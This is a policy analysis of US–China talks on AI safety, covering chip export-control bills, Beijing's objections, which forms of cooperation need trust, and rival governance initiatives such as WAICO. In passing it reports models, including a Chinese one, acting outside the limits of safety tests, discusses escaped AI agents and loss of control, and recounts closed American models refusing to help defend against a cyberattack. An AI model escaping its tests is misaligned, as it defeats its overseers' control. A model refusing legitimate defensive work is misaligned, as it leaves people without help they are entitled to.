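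This argument depends on whether keeping a promise requires a country to give up something significant, not on who runs the talks or whether they are tied to trade. The promises made so far, including the loosely worded human-control understanding, have required little. The incident channel carries the risk that American officials will report accidents while Chinese officials stay silent. Even then, the United States would have a reason to report an escaped American AI agent, because the warning might prevent retaliation. The argument is much stronger against a strict rule on autonomous weapons or a joint slowdown.

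### What this side wants in law

Four bills would write much of the restrictions-first position into law. Three are in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed an earlier version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran. A senior House Republican released a new text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

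| Bill | What it would do | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and let Congress block other advanced-chip licences | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track advanced chips abroad | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment | In the defence bill, in a softer form |
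| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department more power over rented computing | Through the House but not the Senate; the defence bill has a separate remote-access requirement |

Lawmakers were already moving three of the measures into the defence bill in July, before the Huang affair emerged, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Reports that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, then badly weakened the opposition. Nvidia had lobbied a similar measure out of the defence bill in 2025 with White House support, but on 3 December Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the three bills needed, agreed to include them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

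The *AI Overwatch Act* addresses the fear of bargaining most directly. It would ban the sale to China of Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200. The administration already bars these sales, but McGuire says the ban would prevent "future backsliding", which means in practice that Trump could not offer the chips to Xi. If the bill became law in December, the ban would expire around June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. H200 sales could continue case by case, so the bill falls well short of the complete ban Burns wants.

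For other advanced chips, the Act would give Congress 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one by passing a resolution against it, partly because a president can veto the resolution. If the chip procedure works the same way, its main effect will be publicity, and a licence promised at a summit would face a month of public questions before the chips could be exported.

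The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March to approve a version of the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a mechanism for detecting whether they have been diverted to a prohibited destination. One option is to send a signal to the chip from a server in a known place and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

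Periodic audits would also satisfy the committee's version. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. Location checks cannot show who is renting a chip that stays where it should be. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia and Google opposed the bill in September, arguing that even the impression of US government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products.

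Kim sponsors the *MATCH Act* (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) with Schumer and two Republicans. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with Washington's. If they refused, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies, including firms in the Netherlands and Japan that BIS now largely exempts. The Dutch government objects on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

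Negotiators have softened the bill. An earlier draft banned servicing restricted machines in China outright, but the new text would let ASML service them with US permission. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new text would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy.

The *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS directly control the rental of computing power, not just the shipment of chips to data centres. The House had passed it by mid-November, but the Senate had not taken it up. Much of it may become law anyway through the defence bill, which would order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access.

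Castro (2026), who was also alarmed by the Huang affair, argues in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that the government should concentrate on targeted enforcement, because sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors.

For critics who accept talks, the bills would make it easier to believe that the restrictions are separate from the negotiations. Bessent could truthfully tell He Lifeng that he has no power to offer a Blackwell chip. But the bills would not affect what China learns from the talks or whether it keeps its promises. The Commerce Department would also still decide which companies to put on the Entity List and, within the deadlines, how quickly to write the new rules, so officials could still find reasons to wait until after a summit.

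## The case that restrictions weaken the talks

Supporters of the bills in Congress want to stop negotiators from weakening the restrictions. The Chinese government and some Western analysts worry instead that the restrictions will damage the talks. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back and wants them lifted whatever happens in the safety talks. The Western analysts judge them by American interests and think they achieve too little to justify the loss of cooperation.

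### Beijing's objection

In May 2025, after BIS warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's AI chips, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to "contain and suppress" China. Chinese officials mean that Washington wants to stop China from growing stronger and uses military risk as a pretext. If they believe this, they have reason to distrust American safety proposals too. They could see a joint limit on training as another way to keep China behind, and questions about how Chinese laboratories test their models as a way to find weaknesses.

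Chinese ministries seldom say outright that restrictions weaken the talks. Guo Jiakun came close on 14 September, though he did not mention chip controls. Responding to the American executives' calls for a slowdown, he warned against fear-mongering and said that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he objected to spreading "threat narratives", a wider phrase that could cover American warnings about China as well as warnings about AI.

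Beijing also treats unequal access to AI as a danger in itself. In early September Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, spoke at a workshop in Beijing with participants from 37 countries. He said conflict and instability would follow if "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolised AI resources, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026). By that reasoning, the chip controls are a safety problem, and a safety dialogue that excludes them is incomplete. Chinese officials applied this reasoning at the 2024 safety meeting in Geneva, where they objected to American "restrictions and repression", according to the Chinese government's account.

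China's protests have continued since the two governments agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026. On 4 June the Commerce Ministry told Washington to "stop its discriminatory measures", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). On 20 October it objected to a US order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. When it threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, it also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times. So Beijing wants to negotiate over the controls, but the American policy of separation rules that out, at least in the AI talks.

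Guo had been friendlier on 28 September, three days after Xi left Washington. He said China was willing to keep in touch through the AI dialogue as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to National Business Daily (2026). Beijing could later say that a new chip rule had broken those terms and leave the talks, as it has left other security talks over Taiwan. But the terms are vague enough that Beijing could also stay.

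These statements are weak evidence that the controls damage the talks, because a government that wants relief from export controls has good reason to say they harm cooperation, whether or not they do.

### The Western case for relaxing controls

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023. He changed his mind in 2026, partly because of an eight-day trip to China, where he had about 30 conversations about AI and found that people raised safety unprompted. In May he told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and could not help dialogue. He cited their breadth, from chips and chipmaking machines to advice from people with American connections.

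Mallaby openly defends linking the controls to a safety agreement. He said that because the controls had left China only about six months behind, loosening them would be "a trade worth considering" in return for an agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, is more concerned about American rhetoric. In May, Anthropic called for tighter controls and argued that a larger American lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Triolo replied that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and "illicit extraction" would make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

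Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, called the controls "a policy of the past" in November. He argued that Beijing would rather support Huawei and accept weaker chips for a while than use American chips in its AI systems, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. In his view, the controls only help the Chinese government push its companies towards self-sufficiency.

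MacCarthy's November article makes the case for looser export controls. He attributed the arguments for relaxation to an article he wrote in July with Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, but the July article does not call for relaxing controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that export controls are "independent" of the safety talks and should stay out of them. They say Washington should not even consider offering better chips in return for Chinese limits on open-weight models. However, they warn against using the safety talks to restrain Chinese AI, which is a narrower version of Beijing's complaint.

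The argument about self-sufficiency also concerns safety, regardless of how fast Chinese chipmaking is improving. While Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia, Washington can roughly estimate their computing power, and both countries lose something if relations collapse. If the laboratories move to Huawei chips, Washington will know less about their computing power and have less to threaten or offer. That would matter a great deal if the two governments ever tried to limit the largest training runs.

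However, MacCarthy's account of Beijing's motives makes it doubtful that relaxing chip controls would restore this shared supply chain. If Chinese leaders see dependence on Nvidia as a weakness, they will not return to it just because Washington relaxes a licensing rule that it could tighten again. They would also have little reason to thank Washington for chips they don't want their companies to buy. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the Beijing summit in May, partly because China felt less need for relief, yet the two governments still agreed on AI talks.

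China would probably value looser controls on chipmaking machines more, since Huawei's suppliers need the machines to make better chips. But Washington would give up more by loosening those controls, because a factory can keep using a machine for years after the United States stops selling it.

On 13 November, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned, MacCarthy also predicted that Congress or the administration would tighten the rules but that this was unlikely to "scuttle" the safety talks. He was disagreeing with Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, who had written that the scandal was ending "already faint hopes" of cooperation on AI safety. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen despite the remote-access rule, but the technical discussions MacCarthy expected before the summit may not have taken place, so events have confirmed only part of his prediction.

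If he is right, Washington does not need to relax controls to keep China in the talks. It might still relax them because they don't work, but that is an argument about chip policy. To justify relaxing them as a safety measure, supporters have to show that the restrictions make the talks less substantive, even if they don't end them.

### Which cooperation needs trust

In ITIF's *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), Daniel Castro proposes measures including incident reporting, joint research and red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. He argues that the two countries can do all this without shared laws. But some of these activities need far more trust than others. Warning a rival about an escaped AI agent reveals little, while sharing red-team results for a named model shows the rival where that model is weak.

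| Form of cooperation | What a government risks by taking part | Need for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about an accident | Embarrassment and some technical detail | Low |
| Exchange of general testing methods | Teaching the rival something about dangerous capabilities | Moderate |
| Test results for named models | Exposing weaknesses that the rival can exploit or publicise | High |
| Inspection of data centres | Showing the rival hardware, software and customers | High |
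| Joint limits on development | Falling behind if the rival cheats | High |

A new chip rule could discourage China from sharing the results of AI safety tests, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Chinese official thinks that sharing the results would benefit China by 6 points if the United States used them for safety, but harm China by 12 points if the United States used them against Chinese companies. Sharing is worthwhile only if the chance of misuse is below one in three. If the official estimates that chance at 25 per cent, China can expect to gain 1.5 points. If a new chip rule raises the estimate to 40 per cent, China can expect to lose 1.2 points, and the official will keep the results secret.

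China might gain 4 points from sending an accident alert and lose only half a point if the Americans misused it. Sending the alert would then be worthwhile unless the chance of misuse was above about 89 per cent. The chip rule that stops the sharing of test results would not change China's decision to send the alert.

American restrictions give Chinese officials concrete reasons to fear that safety results they share will be used against them. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. If Chinese officials shared a result like that, American experts might help fix the problem, but American officials could also use it to argue for banning Chinese models. The October order to federal agencies makes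 that fear realistic.

American companies have a similar worry. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that China has told users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set safety standards and that authorised auditors test every model against them before release, which could let each country keep using the other's models. Common testing would reduce the reasons for bans, but companies would have to trust the auditors with their newest models while both governments were looking for grounds to exclude them.

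The restrictions would cause even more trouble for inspections. If the two governments agreed to pause certain large training runs and let inspectors check, an American inspector in a Chinese data centre would see which chips it was using. Some might be smuggled Nvidia chips, and if the inspector reported them, the US could add the owner and its suppliers to the Entity List. The owner would therefore want to keep the inspector out even if it had paused the training run as promised.

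Most of what the governments have agreed so far requires relatively little trust. Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wants the dialogue to stay that way for now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own systems safer to protect its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange some information on threats and testing. He calls trust between them "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

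Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe a Chinese statement that a laboratory tests for some danger, but he argues that detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the danger, which helps predict what it will do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with even less, through "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including discussions of incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

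Restrictions can still affect talks of this kind. Officials angry about a chip rule may give short answers or send less senior people. Soon after the Geneva meeting, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean research institute, judged it impossible to fully isolate AI talks from the rest of the US–China relationship. But anger would do less harm to an exchange that serves each side's own interests than to one in which each depends on the other's restraint.

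The Soviet case suggests that regular contact can also build enough trust for some sensitive exchanges while export controls remain in force. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental or unauthorised nuclear launches, even though Washington and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the sharing partly to earlier contacts between the two countries, and finds that a lack of such contacts hindered similar cooperation with China.

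MacCarthy and Schonander similarly propose starting with regular exchanges between technical experts, and discussing red lines and limits on releasing models only after these exchanges have restored a minimum of trust. If new restrictions kept undoing that trust, the two countries might never get past the exchanges. This is a better argument against the restrictions than the claim that they will end the talks, but it concerns cooperation that neither government has yet agreed to attempt.

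### China's own reasons to fear accidents

Beijing can worry about losing control of an AI system without feeling goodwill towards Washington. A day after his remarks on fear-mongering, Guo called for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese authorities had just released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the country's classification of AI risks. MacCarthy also points to a committee affiliated with China's internet regulator, whose new report on frontier AI safety assesses the dangers in much the same terms as Western researchers.

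In the summer of 2026, testers found several models, including Kimi-K3 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, acting outside the limits of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents. Chinese officials could therefore find a warning line useful even if they don't accept an American theory about dangerous AI.

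China has also begun to consider limits on its own developers without getting looser chip controls in return. In July MacCarthy wrote that Beijing was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users.

China's concern about AI safety may be limited. Mallaby's Chinese translator warned him that elites were discussing safety but that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything except accelerate. Mallaby also pointed out that China might restrict a powerful hacking model at home and still let companies release an open-weight version abroad, because it would mainly disrupt Western networks. Self-interest gives Beijing a reason to prevent accidents that hurt China, but much less reason to prevent harm that falls only on other countries. Washington would need a bargain or a threat to get Beijing to prevent that harm.

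### What relaxing controls might buy

McGuire, the former Biden official who wants tighter controls, thinks looser ones would achieve very little. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* concludes from the Chinese complaints in Geneva that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology. If Washington loosened the controls in return for a safety promise, it could not check whether China kept the promise and would have to rely on "China's goodwill".

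Some supporters of dialogue also reject such a deal. In a 2026 Carnegie Endowment article, Scott Singer wrote that Washington should refuse any exchange of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. Sheehan argues that making AI safe is a complex, changing problem, so a government that works on it only as a "half-hearted concession" will do it badly. This objection is strong for research and testing but weaker for a simple act such as closing access to one dangerous model, which a government could do properly even if it only wanted the chips.

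The H200 sales are the closest thing to a test of relaxing restrictions. The policy does not appear to have changed China's drive to build its own chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and there is no public sign that China offered anything on safety in return. The licences reported during the May summit may have improved the mood. But Washington did not present them as part of a safety deal, and it tightened other rules within months, so the sales are weak evidence of what a lasting, negotiated relaxation would achieve.

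Unlike Mallaby, McGuire wants "maximum pressure". He argues that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and that China would then accept limits on both countries because it feared American AI. His own evidence makes the second claim doubtful. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. If so, they would be more suspicious of limits if China were further behind.

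The talks could also disappoint if the delegations lack the right people, a problem that lifting every chip control would not solve. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both governments the people who understand frontier models often lack authority, and the people with authority cannot evaluate the models. In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in testing frontier models but no power over their release.

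Washington may be able to reduce the damage to trust without relaxing any control, by promising not to use test results or accident reports from the dialogue to blacklist Chinese companies or ban their models. That would address the fear of misuse directly and would be a smaller concession than selling better chips. But the Treasury is involved in both the talks and the chip rules, so Chinese officials would have reason to doubt that it would keep information they shared about a company's model out of the next rule.

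## Can rivals over AI rules agree on common ones?

Separation works only if two governments can compete over whose AI rules the world adopts and still agree on some rules for both. Whether they can depends on the kind of rule, because the two countries are competing for something different with technical standards, national laws that other countries copy, and international commitments.

### Standards, laws and commitments

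A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a method for measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice. Companies can usually choose whether to follow one, but members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. If a Chinese test became the international standard, a country writing import rules for AI would probably start from that test, and Chinese companies would already know how to pass it.

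Countries compete over standards mostly for commercial gain, but rivals often want a common standard because it lets them sell the same product everywhere. American and Chinese companies wrote the 5G mobile standards together. In June 2020, a year after putting Huawei on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department allowed American companies to share some technology with Huawei in standards bodies because it feared they would otherwise hold back and lose influence. So the United States has already combined export restrictions with common standards. But 5G standards cover how devices connect, whereas an AI standard may also have to define what counts as a harmful answer, which is a political question.

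China is working on AI testing standards too. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that, at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese state research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. The World Internet Conference's *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* (2025) lists differing "governance philosophies" and the absence of developing countries among the obstacles to common standards.

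A country can also spread its rules without negotiation, by passing a law that others imitate. China generally requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to file their services with the authorities, and companies had filed 1,112 services by the end of August 2026, according to Zhejiang Daily. The United States has no comparable federal law. The order Trump signed on 2 June asks developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

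Countries without AI laws are looking at both the Chinese and American approaches. An Indonesian official told a legal forum in November that his country was at an early stage and wanted to learn from "China and other countries", according to Guangming Online's *The Rule of Law Safeguards AI for Good* (2026). Such a government can take content labels from China and voluntary testing from the United States. Sam Daws, an adviser at Oxford University, sees "a high degree of similarity" between European, American and Chinese legislation on testing, safe deployment and monitoring, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). This overstates the similarity for the United States, where individual states have passed most of the relevant laws.

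International commitments are promises between governments, from treaties to single sentences in a communiqué. The US and China compete over who takes part in them and which organisation is in charge. China favours the UN, where every country has a vote, while the US administration prefers groups of partners that it can lead. A bilateral promise avoids that choice until someone proposes inviting other countries to join.

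### What China proposes

Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang opened the Shanghai conference where China released the plan, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Most of the plan's 13 points concern development, including computing infrastructure, data, energy and the use of AI in industry. The point on safety proposes testing for risks, matching controls to the level of risk, and sharing information about threats. The plan treats the UN as the main channel for international rules.

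At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. The agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

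Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, which fits awkwardly with China's support for the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres does not seem to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's Shanghai headquarters will still give China more influence over the agenda than it has in Geneva or New York.

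So far, China has mainly offered members help rather than asking them to follow rules. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Many governments want this kind of help. Tanner and colleagues report that when the UN consulted governments, companies and civil society before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

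Open-weight models are the commercial side of the programme. Wang Congqing, a Stanford University researcher, said in November that models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi were becoming the first choice of developers in Asia, Africa and Latin America (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Let AI Move Towards Openness*). Alibaba, which makes Qwen, also offers cheap computing power and help with deployment. The models also appeal to some Western users. The head of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, told the UN Security Council in September that closed American models had refused to help his team fight off a cyberattack. The team used an open Chinese model instead, Roytburg reported.

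Yet open-weight models are a weak way to export rules. A ministry that downloads a Chinese model can retrain it to discuss subjects that Chinese censors forbid, and nobody in China can switch it off. It would have neither freedom if it depended on a closed American model. China gains users, goodwill and engineers who know its tools, but it has less control over how people use them.

Chinese leaders present all this as the opposite of American policy. In July Xi called on countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, according to Xinhua. Li said China opposed a "digital iron curtain" when he opened the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*). The conference also published an 18-point initiative on open AI (Xia, 2026, *Wuzhen Summit Yields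 Rich Results*).

Washington has been building its own group. In June the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners joined, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth. One of the new partners, Kazakhstan, also became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later, so at least one government has joined both groups.

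### How they have acted in shared forums

| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Supported | Proposed |
| Paris summit statement on inclusive AI, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
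| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) AI Initiative, November 2025 | Joined | Joined |
| UN vote appointing a scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Against | For |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The American position changed more than the Chinese one. Under Biden, each country backed the other's UN resolution within four months, even though the chip controls were already in force. Since Trump's return, Washington has opposed most texts that give an international body a role in AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the scientific panel, which 117 countries supported, although the panel has no power over anyone. Its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their July report, to avoid politicising the evidence.

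Washington takes part in some of the UN's work on AI. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. In September 2025 Trump offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and hoped the UN would play a constructive part. He seems to object more to international control over AI than to international action on a particular weapon.

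China has been less cooperative on military AI. In December 2023 it abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported. In 2024 the United States endorsed a blueprint for military AI agreed at a summit in Seoul, but China declined to. In November 2025, however, the United States and Russia voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, while China did not vote against it. In February 2026 neither the United States nor China backed the declaration of a military AI summit in Spain.

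Neither government has therefore shown much interest in binding rules on autonomous weapons. The American position may still be changing, since Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update its directive on such weapons within 90 days. The understanding on human control that Bessent announced in November goes further than either country has recently gone at these meetings, which is another reason to read it narrowly.

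The United States boycotted the 2025 Johannesburg summit of the G20, a group of large economies. China and the other members adopted a declaration there that supported an AI initiative for Africa. The United States then took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and chose to focus on energy supplies, new technologies and cutting regulation. That agenda leaves room to discuss AI as a source of growth, but it is an unlikely starting point for common limits. The leaders are not due to meet until mid-December, in Miami.

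At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed worldwide rules that might restrict or hold back AI. He also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate to prevent AI security risks. China's Foreign Ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no mechanism for this.

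Trump rejected rules for everyone, while Xi proposed coordination between two governments, so both could get what they asked for. Two days earlier, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the APEC officials' meetings, had said that members had reached a consensus on AI (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). APEC texts are not binding, which makes consensus easier. The AI Initiative that both countries joined in 2025 covered innovation, skills and infrastructure and set no limits.

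Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call, even though its promises were modest. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web. The United States and China had agreed less than seven weeks earlier to alert each other about incidents, so they probably had little objection to alerts. But each may have seen no advantage in joining a French initiative that its main rival had not joined.

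### Where they agree and where they don't

Neither government wants a slowdown, though China's Foreign Ministry has been less blunt about it than Trump.

Both governments also talk about keeping humans in control of AI and stopping criminals and terrorists from misusing it. Since May, Bessent has given preventing such misuse as a reason for the talks. Xi's 2023 initiative called for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised crime, and in July 2026 he asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The incident channel is meant to deal with these same dangers.

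China and the US are less alike in how they handle AI risks at home. Lan and He, in Caixin's *AI Risk Prevention and Governance* (2026), say China's existing tools rely on filing, security assessments and content labels, and mainly target malicious use and technical failures. These concerns are familiar in Washington, but China requires companies to act on them, while the Trump administration mostly relies on voluntary action.

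Common rules are hardest to agree on when they cover content. Since 2023 China has required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Its 2024 technical guidance told developers to test each model with at least 500 questions it should refuse, and to ensure that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. If the two governments tried to agree on such a list, they could quickly settle on questions about growing a dangerous virus or attacking a power station. But Chinese officials would also want to include questions about overthrowing the Communist Party, which no American official could accept.

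Washington also has views on what models should say about politics. In its 2025 Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The same month, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models. A model could therefore fail one side's safety test for answers the other side considers honest. The practical solution is to leave political content out of any joint test.

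Both governments appeal to sovereignty, but for different purposes. For Trump, it means that no international body may tell American developers what to build. For Beijing, it also means that each government decides what AI content its citizens may see, and that foreign suppliers must respect this. Chinese officials also claim a right of access to technology. Pakistan, a WAICO member, made a version of this claim at the Security Council in September, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported. Countries subject to export controls see them as such instruments.

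The disagreement over the UN follows from these positions. China can expect many developing countries to support its view of access and sovereignty, so it gains from a forum where they have most of the votes. The United States would probably lose those votes and has little reason to accept the outcome. But Beijing would also find it hard to justify settling the rules privately with Washington after arguing publicly that a few countries should not govern AI.

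### The World Internet Conference report

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published at Wuzhen in November, is the best recent example of Chinese experts adopting Western safety vocabulary. MacCarthy likened the report to Western research, and its title uses "frontier AI", a term that British and American developers and officials made popular in 2023. Experts stressed the need to identify frontier risks and gaps in governance during the drafting, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), which plans to publish such a report every year.

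Zeng Yi, the chair of the conference's AI committee, told Guangming Online that countries should notify each other of safety incidents so that the same accident does not recur elsewhere. He also said research had shown that a model can be made very safe without any real loss of ability. If so, neither country would have to fall behind to be careful. However, the claim is easier to defend for making a model refuse dangerous requests than for delaying its release to run more tests.

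Engineers at the same event acknowledged the risks of their own products. A DeepSeek researcher said colleagues were limiting some abilities of open models to make them less dangerous, according to Guangming Online's *From "Fasten Your Seat Belt" to "People First"* (2026). Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen, said that developers cannot recall an open model after release and that others may remove its safeguards. American critics of open-weight models raise similar concerns.

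But the report is not a statement of Chinese policy. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and its first chairman was the head of China's internet regulator, but it is formally an international organisation whose founders include a mobile industry association. Its reports also draw on foreign experts. Its 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, lists a Cambridge researcher beside Zeng at the head of its contributors, along with staff of Chinese state institutes and companies. Some of the vocabulary may sound Western because Western contributors helped to choose it. The Chinese government evidently tolerates these ideas and may welcome them, but no ministry has to act on them.

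An official framework published in September is stronger evidence. TC260, a national standards committee, drew up the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the internet regulator. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and that its speed and direction might escape human prediction and control. An appendix covers the risks of AI agents. These concerns are close to those of Western safety researchers, and they come from people who write the standards that Chinese companies follow.

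The framework gives development and safety equal weight. It calls innovation and development the "first priority" and makes preventing safety risks its starting point and end goal. But the regulator behind it does not lead the talks with Bessent and has no authority over the PLA. The shared vocabulary should help negotiators understand each other when they discuss loss of control in civilian systems, but it is much weaker evidence of what China would accept for its armed forces.

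### What a common minimum could include

Two rivals can agree on a rule while still competing if neither is trying to win customers or allies by rejecting it. Nobody chooses a Chinese or American model because its developer hides accidents or because it helps terrorists make a virus. Neither country would therefore lose much influence by requiring developers to report serious incidents or by banning AI help with biological weapons. The same is true of keeping nuclear launches under human control, which both countries accepted in 2024.

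Common rules work best if they specify a result and leave each country to choose the method. Suppose China and the United States agreed that no model should give a beginner working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. China could check this when companies file their services with regulators, and the United States could use its voluntary testing agreements with developers. Neither would have to adopt the other's system or recommend it to other countries, such as Indonesia. An agreement that required a government licence before release would endorse something like the Chinese approach, which Trump's June order expressly rejects.

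A limit on open-weight models could settle much of the contest in America's favour, because Chinese developers rely on them to win users abroad while the leading American developers sell access to closed ones. A ban on releasing the parameters of any model above a certain level would leave the American companies' business almost untouched. A limit based on a specific danger, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack without help, would be fairer and easier to justify, but it would still fall mainly on China. Beijing might reasonably ask for something in return, which would tie the safety talks to other issues.

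Other clauses would sound harmless but favour China. A joint promise not to overstretch the concept of national security would echo Xi's July speech and give Beijing a text to quote against every new chip rule. A sentence respecting each country's right to govern AI content under its own laws could look like American approval of censorship. Washington would also concede a lot by letting a UN body enforce bilateral commitments.

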